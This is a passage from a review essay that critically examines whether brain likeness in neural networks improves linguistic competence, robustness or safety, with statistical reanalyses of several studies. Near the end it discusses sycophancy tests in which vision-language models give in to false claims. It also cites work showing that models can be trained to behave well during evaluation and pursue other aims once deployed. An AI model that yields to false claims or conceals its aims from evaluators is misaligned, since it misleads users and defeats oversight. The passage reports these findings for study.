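The control models went through the same procedure, including gradient reversal, but with the scans in shuffled order. They therefore got the same extra training in predicting words and kept their match to the brain. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if the two predicted words about equally well and the one trained on unshuffled scans matched the brain significantly less. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* scans, the model pairs for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

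### Damage across more than 200 datasets

The researchers tested the models on Holmes, a benchmark of more than 200 datasets that measure what linguistic information a model's activations contain. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on the activations. One task is to recognize that "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is ungrammatical.

A model wins on a dataset if its average result over six runs is significantly better than its counterpart's. The control models won significantly more often overall. The table shows the result for each model and set of scans, and its last column compares the original model with a version that Merlin and Toneva trained toward the brain data by leaving out the reversal.

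| Model and scans | Control against misaligned model | Subfields with significant damage | Model trained toward the brain against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | *p* < 0.001 | all five | no clear gain |
| BERT, Moth | *p* < 0.01 | syntax, semantics | better, *p* < 0.05 |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | *p* = 0.055 | none | better in discourse only |
| GPT-2, Moth | no consistent effect | none | better, *p* < 0.001 |
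| Llama, *Harry Potter* | *p* < 0.001 | syntax, semantics | better, *p* < 0.001 |
| Llama, Moth | *p* < 0.001 | syntax, morphology | better, *p* < 0.01 |

The five subfields are syntax, semantics, morphology (the forms of words), reasoning and discourse (how sentences connect). When Merlin and Toneva averaged over all six combinations, the control models did better in every subfield, but the difference was not significant in any of them. Damage appeared most often in syntax and semantics. Those two subfields also cover most of the benchmark's topics, so an equal effect on discourse or morphology would be harder to detect.

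Merlin and Toneva call the damage substantial, but a win rate shows how often one model did better, not by how much. A tiny difference in accuracy counts as a win if the results vary little enough across the six runs.

They attribute the inconsistent GPT-2 result on the Moth stories to weak removal of brain information, since the match to the brain fell significantly for only three participants. Weak removal can't fully explain the GPT-2 results, because with the *Harry Potter* scans the match fell significantly for seven participants and the damage still narrowly missed significance.

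### Whether the damage comes from losing brain likeness

Merlin and Toneva show that removing the information that predicts the brain scans harms the model. They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but the removed information could matter for reasons unrelated to brains.

Suppose a model's activations encode whether each word is a noun or a verb, and that nouns and verbs produce somewhat different brain responses. The output that predicts brain responses will use this information, so gradient reversal will tend to erase it. A classifier that labels nouns and verbs will then do worse. Erasing the same information using a list of nouns and verbs, without any brain data, would do the same damage.

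The shuffled scans do not rule this out, because they give the brain output nothing consistent to learn and so leave the reversal little to erase. Matching the models on word prediction does not rule it out either, because the researchers measured it on held-out parts of the same chapter or stories. A model can still predict this text well after losing information that other tests require.

As with the vision networks, a better control would be an equally informative target that contains no brain data, such as another language model's activations. Researchers would make this target as hard to predict as the scans, then use gradient reversal to remove as much information about it as the misaligned models lost about the scans. If this damaged the models just as much, the scans would be only one of several ways to find generally useful information.

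A further test would subtract from the scans everything that can be predicted from known features of the text, such as word meanings, parts of speech and sentence structure. Gradient reversal would then remove only what the model shares with the brain beyond those features. If competence still fell, the case that brain likeness itself helps would be much stronger.

The models trained toward the brain avoid the problem of erased information, and they outperformed the control models in all six combinations. However, only the controls had gone through gradient reversal, so the two groups differed in more than the scans used to train them. Compared with the original models, the advantage was clear in four combinations, but extra training on the stories, which the original models did not receive, could have contributed. Training toward shuffled scans without gradient reversal would be a fairer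 control.

### Simple features behind language brain scores

What the misaligned models lost depends on what language brain scores measure. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed three widely used sets of recordings, focusing on one in which people read short passages and the scanner took one image after each sentence. An earlier study had reported that GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, explained all the explainable variation in one set of recordings.

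That study had split the sentences at random, so it could fit the map on one sentence of a passage and test it on the next. fMRI signals change slowly, so images taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which passage a sentence came from and how close it was to the others in that passage. With random splits, this predictor did better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

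When the researchers kept each passage together, the results for GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers going from worst to best. Most of the remaining score came from sentence length, a sentence's position in its passage, and word representations that ignore context. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little.

Untrained language models also predict brain scans surprisingly well, which some researchers took as evidence that their design is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues found that an untrained GPT2-XL explained nothing in the scans beyond what sentence length and position explained. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (*From Language to Cognition*, 2025) tested models on topics absent from the fitting data, and untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. They attribute the untrained models' score to the way the models combine information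 across words. The two explanations may overlap, since a network that combines information across words can also capture how many words there are.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether different measures can distinguish real text from random strings of words. A fitted linear map could, but centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure Rahbar used for language models, gave both similar scores.

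*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predict brain responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French. It suggests this match may mainly reflect the meanings of words rather than a shared way of processing language. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) similarly argues that prediction scores alone do not establish alignment.

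Merlin and Toneva avoided the problem with random splits by dividing their text into consecutive parts. But if word meanings account for much of a brain score, gradient reversal probably erased some information about them, and worse performance on semantic tests would be unsurprising.

### Adding brain data to speech models

Speech models take recorded sound as input, and their match to the brain's language regions depends heavily on the sounds themselves. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), Moussa, Klakow and Toneva tried to change this by training three such models, Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of Whisper, to predict fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They trained a separate copy of each model for each person.

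This "brain-tuning" raised the match to new scans of the language regions by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. To measure how much the match relied on sound, the researchers subtracted the part of the activations that simple sound features could predict, then measured the match again. A drop from 0.40 to 0.30, for example, would mean that 25% of the match depended on those features. This share fell for all three models in the language regions after brain-tuning.

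Brain-tuned models also did better than the originals on five of six tasks, including recognizing speech and identifying the intent of spoken commands, but not on emotion recognition. Moussa and colleagues compared brain-tuning with training on several other targets, though they tested the last two in the table only on Wav2vec2.0.

| Training target | Performance on the tasks |
|---|---|
| Scans matched to the wrong audio | Generally worse than the original model |
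| Activations of a larger speech model | Equal to or better than the original, but usually below brain-tuning |
| The story audio alone | About the same as the original |
| Activations of the text models GPT-2 and Llama 2 | Better than the original on two tasks, where Llama 2 also slightly beat brain-tuning |

These controls are stronger than Merlin and Toneva's because some of the targets contain useful information but no brain data. They show that the gains did not come from the extra audio or from just any prediction task. But the two tasks on which Llama 2 did better were also the ones brain-tuning helped most, so brain scans were neither the only source of those gains nor the best one.

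The same two tasks are weak tests of understanding. One is to identify which of 39 speech sounds occur in a recording. The other is to sort recorded sentences into three types, such as sentences written to reveal a speaker's dialect. Moussa and colleagues argue that both must benefit from knowledge of meaning, since training on a text model's activations helped. But those activations also contain information about which words are present, which could be enough to explain the improvement. The spoken-command task is better evidence for their claim, because brain-tuning improved performance on it and training on the text model's activations did not.

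The gains shrank as the speech models got larger, but grew with more brain data. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) trained each model on three people's scans together, with about 16 hours of stories per person. The tuned models matched the brain up to 50% better than the originals, and needed about a fifth as much data from a new person to reach the originals' best score.

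This follow-up tested abilities only on the speech-sound and sentence-type tasks. Performance improved with more brain data until it matched that of models trained on Llama 2's activations. For these two tasks, an engineer could therefore get the same gain by training on a text model's activations, without collecting brain scans.

### Competence grows after brain alignment levels off

If becoming more brain-like makes a language model more competent, brain likeness and competence should rise together during training. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each model with brain recordings at 34 points during its training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

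The models' match to the brain's language network hardly changed over the first 128 million training tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, and stayed roughly level. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar course, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better when the researchers used the same number of units from each model. Vision networks' match to the brain shows a similar plateau as training compute grows.

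The early plateau may occur partly because the brain's language network specializes in language and contributes little to arithmetic or general reasoning. As models improve at reasoning, they could become more like other brain regions, which this study was not designed to test. The results also don't contradict Merlin and Toneva, because a model might need some of the information it shares with the language network and still gain most of its later abilities from something else. But among well-trained models, alignment with this network is a poor guide to which model is more capable.

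The match to human behavior also changes during training. People tend to slow down at unexpected words, so researchers compare reading times with a word's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

*Model Connectomes* (2025) cites Oh and Schuler (2023), who found that a language model's surprisal predicts human reading times best after about two billion training tokens. With more training, a model may learn to predict words that still surprise people, which makes it better at predicting text but worse at predicting reading times.

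AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked how well language models matched the brain during training, and how well they matched the reading times of 180 people. The two measures rose together only up to about two billion tokens. Later in training, they were negatively correlated in the larger models. The match to the brain was changing very little by then, so this correlation may reflect small fluctuations.

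Further training can still raise competence and brain alignment together. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 models and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, substantially improved both. The study gave people and models a sentence-understanding task, so its results may apply more to language than to reasoning.

### A test on shifted reasoning problems

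*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) came closer to measuring robustness. The study used fMRI scans of ten people solving 70 logic problems written with made-up words. The problems were either syllogisms, about membership of groups, or transitive problems, about the order of things.

Ten language models explained about 76% of the explainable variation in reasoning regions across all the problems, but only about 27% within each type of problem. Much of the higher score therefore came from differences between the two types.

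The researchers fitted a linear map *W* from a model's activations *x* to the brain responses *y*. They then calculated how the activations would have to change for the predicted response to resemble the measured one more closely:

$$g = W^{\top}\,\nabla_{Wx}\, S(Wx,\, y)$$

Here *S* measures similarity, and *g* is the direction in which to push the activations. Pushes within a set limit could correct every wrong answer given by six of the models. When the researchers replaced the scans with random data, the pushes worked much less often. The only possible answers were "true" and "false", so any push that changed a wrong answer also corrected it, which makes the corrections less impressive.

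The test on new problems is more informative. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models so that their activations moved toward brain-guided targets, such as those that had produced correct answers. They then tested the models on problems with reordered premises, additional premises, or propositional logic, which was absent from the training problems. Accuracy rose on problems with reordered or additional premises, and most models also improved on propositional logic. The largest reported gain was 13 percentage points.

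This is evidence that brain-guided training can help under distribution shift. But choosing targets that had produced correct answers requires knowing those answers, so the training could pass on information about correct reasoning that did not come from the scans. A control could use a stronger language model's activations in place of the scans and select the successful targets in the same way. The new problems were not designed to fool any particular model, so they don't show whether brain guidance helps against adversarial text.

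## Brain likeness as a sign of safe behavior

Some researchers hope that brain likeness will make AI systems safer in general, not just better at handling altered inputs. A system that represents the world as people do might learn human values more easily, or stick to the truth when a user presses it to agree with a falsehood. Experiments give some support to the idea about values, but the most direct test of behavior under pressure compared only 12 models and is inconclusive. Even a real correlation would not make likeness a dependable sign of safety, because developers would start to select and train models for it.

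### The case for copying the brain

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people usually handle new situations well, explore safely and cooperate. They attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and propose that neuroscience might show engineers how to build them into machines. Their main concern is future AI agents that act with little supervision. Besides robustness, they hope for progress on specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that it works as intended).

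One proposal from Mineault and colleagues is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data. Ordinary training rewards a system for the right output, which it may reach by a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Brain recordings contain information about how a person reached an answer, so they could help a system learn the method as well as the answer. Mineault and colleagues think this might help most with moral judgment and other tasks that people find hard to label or explain. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same approach as a way to "inject" biological robustness into AI. Merlin and Toneva also mention safety and trustworthiness as reasons for interest in brain-aligned language models, although they tested only linguistic competence.

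Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly shown brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to safety. In their simulation, an adversarially trained network stood in for the brain. Student networks learned from its labels, and some also learned to match its representational similarities on unaltered inputs. With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45% for students trained on labels alone and 62% for those that also matched similarities. Adversarial training reached 68%, and also matching similarities added at most about one percentage point.

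On CIFAR-10, the benefit of matching shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to the stand-in's activations. This is a concern because real brain recordings are noisy. The simulation also included no students that matched an ordinary, non-robust network, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point gain depended on the stand-in being robust.

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on brain scans improves language models' moral judgment. They fine-tuned four models on a standard set of moral questions, on fMRI scans of people rating how moral various actions were, or on both. Adding the scans did not consistently improve the models' answers over training on the questions alone. It also didn't make the models more brain-like. For example, one model's activations correlated with new scans at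 0.217 before fine-tuning and 0.213 after. The experiment therefore can't show whether greater brain likeness would improve moral judgment.

### Learning values from similar actions

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested the narrower hypothesis that an agent would learn people's values with fewer harmful mistakes if it judged the similarity of actions as people do. For example, a robot penalized for stealing candy should conclude that stealing coins is also wrong, without having to try it.

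In a simple case of their theory, the agent has tried two actions with moral scores *y*₁ and *y*₂. It predicts the score of a new action as

$$\hat y = \frac{c\,(y_1+y_2)}{1+s}$$

where *s* is the similarity of the two old actions and *c* is the similarity of the new action to each of them. Suppose the old actions scored −2 and −1, and *s* is 0.5. If *c* is 0.6, as people might judge it, the prediction is −1.2. An agent with *c* = 0.1 predicts −0.2 and sees little wrong with the new action.

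To test this with human data, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". They asked 200 people to rate the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and popularity, and another 200 to rate how similar pairs of actions were. They also obtained similarity tables from 20 language models, whose correlations with the table of human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. A simple learning agent used one of these tables to choose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, receiving a score after each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

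On the new actions, agents with more human-like tables acted more morally. Likeness correlated at 0.63 with the average morality of their choices and at −0.69 with the number of immoral ones. The results were less clear during learning, when safe exploration matters. Average morality again rose with likeness (0.36), but so did the number of immoral choices (0.14). Wynn and colleagues found that agents with more human-like tables chose more actions just below the cutoff for "immoral" but far fewer severely bad ones.

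More human-like tables also helped agents choose among new actions on eight of the other nine scales. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult. The reported *p*-values are too low. Some correlations as low as 0.13 have *p* < 0.0001, which is impossible with 20 models, so the analysis must have counted repeated runs of the same model as independent. A correlation of 0.63 would still be significant with 20 independent models, but 13 of the 20 tested came from one software library.

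The researchers also moved the language models' tables step by step toward the human one, and the agents improved. Because this changed likeness directly, it is stronger evidence than the correlations. As a control, they built a table from the lengths of the descriptions. Agents using it chose new actions with an average morality of 52 out of 100, compared with 71 for agents using the human table.

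But a table of lengths contains no information about what the actions mean. People may also call two actions similar partly because both are wrong, so the human table may already contain some of the moral judgments the agent has to learn. A stricter control would remove the part of the similarity ratings that the moral scores can predict.

The effect was much weaker when nine chat models chose the actions themselves. Brain likeness correlated at 0.10 with the average morality of their choices and at −0.16 with the number of immoral choices. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, so there was little room for improvement.

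Human-like similarities make human values easier to learn, but the reward determines what an agent does with that knowledge. In the formula above, reversing the sign of every score reverses every prediction, so an agent rewarded for actions that people condemn would benefit from these similarities just as much.

### Pressing models to agree with falsehoods

In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether brain likeness predicts resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They studied 12 vision-language models, which combine a vision network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. They scored likeness by how well the vision networks' activations predicted fMRI responses from eight people in six groups of brain regions. One group covered early visual cortex (V1 to V3 and part of V4), four covered areas selective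 for bodies, faces, places or words, and the last covered broader processing streams.

Each test paired a photograph with a false claim, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there, and asked the model to agree or disagree. If it disagreed, the model received a more forceful second prompt. Each model received 6,400 of these two-turn tests, for a total of 76,800 across all models. Depending on the model, between 3.7% and 99.5% of the false claims were eventually accepted.

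Overall brain likeness did not significantly predict this share (*r* = −0.255, *p* = 0.424). Likeness to early visual cortex correlated more strongly with it (*r* = −0.441). Shah and colleagues recalculated this correlation on many random resamples of the 12 models, a method called bootstrapping, and got a 95% interval of −0.740 to −0.031. Because the interval excludes zero, they call early visual likeness a reliable predictor. They suggest that a vision network that preserves edges and positions gives the language model stronger evidence against a false claim.

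The conventional test gives a weaker result. For a correlation *r* across *n* models, the test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = -0.441\sqrt{\frac{10}{0.806}} \approx -1.55$$

With 12 models, if there were no relationship, about 15% of such studies would find a correlation at least this strong in either direction (*p* ≈ 0.15). The correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.58 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The standard 95% interval runs from about −0.81 to 0.18, which includes zero. Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow with so few models. Shah and colleagues' permutation test, which counted only negative correlations, gave *p* = 0.071.

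They also left out one model at a time and found that the correlation stayed negative in all 12 cases. They put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 0.001, but the 12 calculations are far from independent, because any two share ten of their 11 models. Likeness to place-selective areas passed the same check even though its correlation was only −0.178.

A further analysis correlated likeness to each of the six groups of regions with resistance to each of five kinds of false claim. Only one of the 30 correlations was significant at the 0.05 level, between early visual likeness and resistance to claims that a visible object was absent (*r* = −0.597, *p* = 0.040). If likeness had no relationship with sycophancy, 30 tests would still produce 1.5 significant results on average. The one significant result also misses the usual corrected threshold for 30 tests, which is *p* < 0.0017.

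Individual models show how much the likeness score leaves out.

| Model | Early visual likeness | False claims accepted at first | Rejected claims later accepted | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.350 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.340 | 7.8% | 0.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.362 | 13.4% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.329 | 88.6% | 87.3% | 98.6% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.273 | 82.3% | 97.3% | 99.5% |

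Qwen2-VL-2B scored highest of the 12 models on early visual likeness to the brain, but it gave in to pressure on 69% of the claims it had first rejected. Its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was less brain-like by this measure and almost never gave in. The likeness score covers only the vision network, so it doesn't reflect anything the language model has learned about resisting pressure.

The sycophancy measure is also flawed because all the claims were false, so a model that answers "agree" to every claim counts as completely sycophantic, even if its answers don't depend on the picture. Five models accepted more than 80% of the claims before any extra pressure. The share of rejected claims that a model later accepted is closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy, and its correlation with overall likeness was only −0.10 (*p* = 0.747).

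Two of the models also have identical sycophancy results throughout, which is unlikely for different models. The list of downloaded files shows that the one labeled 8 billion parameters has 450 million. These entries need checking, because each model can strongly affect the correlations in such a small sample. Leaving out PaliGemma2-10B alone weakens the early visual correlation to −0.325.

Shah and colleagues recommend training vision networks to match early visual cortex and then measuring sycophancy again. That would be a better test than adding more models to the correlation, if it also included versions trained on shuffled scans and balanced the false claims with true ones.

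### Choosing models by likeness

Suppose that likeness does predict some kind of safe behavior. A developer could then use it to choose among models, and the benefit would depend on the strength of the correlation. In the first version of Hoak and colleagues' survey, neural scores explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness, a correlation of about 0.36. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the top tenth of models by likeness are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in likeness. Their average gain in robustness is then

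$$0.36 \times 1.75 \approx 0.63$$

standard deviations. About a quarter of the chosen models would still be less robust than the average model. Choosing the top tenth by robustness itself would gain the full 1.75 standard deviations. For the largest attacks in the later version of the survey, neural scores explained only 2.9% of the variance, which reduces the gain from choosing by likeness to 0.30. These figures already include the effect of measurement errors like those that made model-recovery tests fail.

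A gain measured in standard deviations is also relative to the models being compared. If nearly all of them fail under a realistic attack, a model 0.63 standard deviations better than average will probably fail too.

The assumption of normal distributions matters most for the highest-scoring models. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, choosing by the measure still helps. But if extreme errors are common enough, the correlation between measure and goal becomes negative among the top scorers. A developer who picked the most brain-like model might then do worse than one who picked a moderately brain-like one.

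Brain likeness is useful as a sign of safe behavior only if it adds to what direct tests already show. If a direct safety test correlated at 0.8 with good behavior in real use and at 0.45 with likeness, likeness would correlate with good behavior at 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 even if it added no information beyond the test. General capability can produce a similar correlation. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many AI safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so developers can present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. Researchers should therefore check whether likeness still predicts safe behavior among models with equal capability and equal results on direct tests.

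Brain likeness would be most useful for detecting failures that direct tests can't reveal. Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Shah and colleagues, showed that a model can be trained to behave well during evaluation and pursue other aims once in use. Researchers could build models with and without such hidden behavior and compare their likeness scores to see whether likeness helps detect it. Until they do, a high score is no reason to skip or shorten other checks.

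### Training models to raise the score

Training a model to score high on brain likeness is riskier than using the score to choose between models, because training can weaken the link between the score and safe behavior. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down once someone uses it for control.

One reason a measure can fail once it becomes a target is that the score and the goal may share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are both longer and better because they are more informative. Rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes this and three other ways a measure can fail as a target.

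Brain likeness and robustness could be correlated because adversarial training raises both, even if likeness doesn't cause robustness. Suppose adversarial training raises a network's likeness score from 0.35 to 0.40 and its accuracy under attack from 1% to 30%. If an engineer instead raised the score to 0.40 by training with a penalty based on brain data, accuracy under attack could stay at 1%.

Training can also raise a model's brain-similarity score without reproducing the information the brain uses. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it to maximize its similarity to neural recordings from monkeys. They then tested whether the result contained the information the monkeys needed for their task, such as whether to attend to color or motion. With some measures, including centered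 kernel alignment (CKA), even a score close to the maximum did not guarantee that the result contained this information.

CKA allows this because it depends mostly on the strongest patterns in the recordings. Suppose that the brain's responses consist of two independent patterns with variances *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, and a model reproduces only the first. Its score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2}}$$

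If the first pattern accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%, a model that captures only the first scores 0.994. That model could lack all of the animal's information about which feature to attend to and still score almost perfectly. Cloos and colleagues found that optimizing for another measure, angular Procrustes, captured weaker patterns much earlier, so the choice of measure matters a great deal.

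Training on brain data can make networks more robust. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, networks that learned to match scans of late visual areas became harder to attack. The researchers found this by attacking the trained networks. A developer who trains on a likeness score would have to do the same, because a rise in that score is no longer independent evidence of robustness.

### Human errors and predictable errors

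A model that matches people more closely also matches some of their faults. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favor their own groups and use mental shortcuts that others can exploit. They therefore recommend copying selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leaving out known faults. Likeness scores don't separate desirable properties from faults. For example, a model can score higher on a measure of behavioral alignment by making the same mistakes as people.

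False evidence can also persuade people. In Shah and colleagues' tests, the models accepted 86.5% of false claims backed by statistics and 77.5% of those citing a specific authority, but only 40% of those relying on extreme pressure. The researchers compare this with how people respond to persuasion. If the comparison is right, making a model more human-like could make it easier to deceive in these ways.

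Supporters of brain-inspired AI can reply that human-like failures are at least easier to foresee. People have long experience of human mistakes and can plan for them, for example by requiring a second person to check an important decision. In his part of the roadmap, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes "alien errors", which are mistakes that no person or animal would make, such as calling a cow a camel because it is standing on sand. Zador argues that there are too many such errors for engineers to fix one by one. He also argues that a self-driving car that occasionally swerved to hit a child playing in a yard would be unacceptable, even if it had fewer accidents overall than human drivers.

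This is a good reason to want AI systems that fail on the same inputs as people, but a weaker reason to rely on existing brain scores, which mostly measure responses to ordinary pictures. The strongest vision models match or beat people on many unusual distortions but still make mistakes on different pictures than people do. Zador also proposes a different remedy, which is to train AI systems through stages that resemble evolution, beginning with basic perception and movement.

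Researchers could test the claim about foreseeability by showing people new inputs, asking them where a model will fail, and checking whether their predictions are more accurate for models with higher likeness scores. If so, likeness scores would help developers judge how well human reviewers can anticipate a model's errors, but developers would still need other tests to find out how often those errors occur and how much harm they do.
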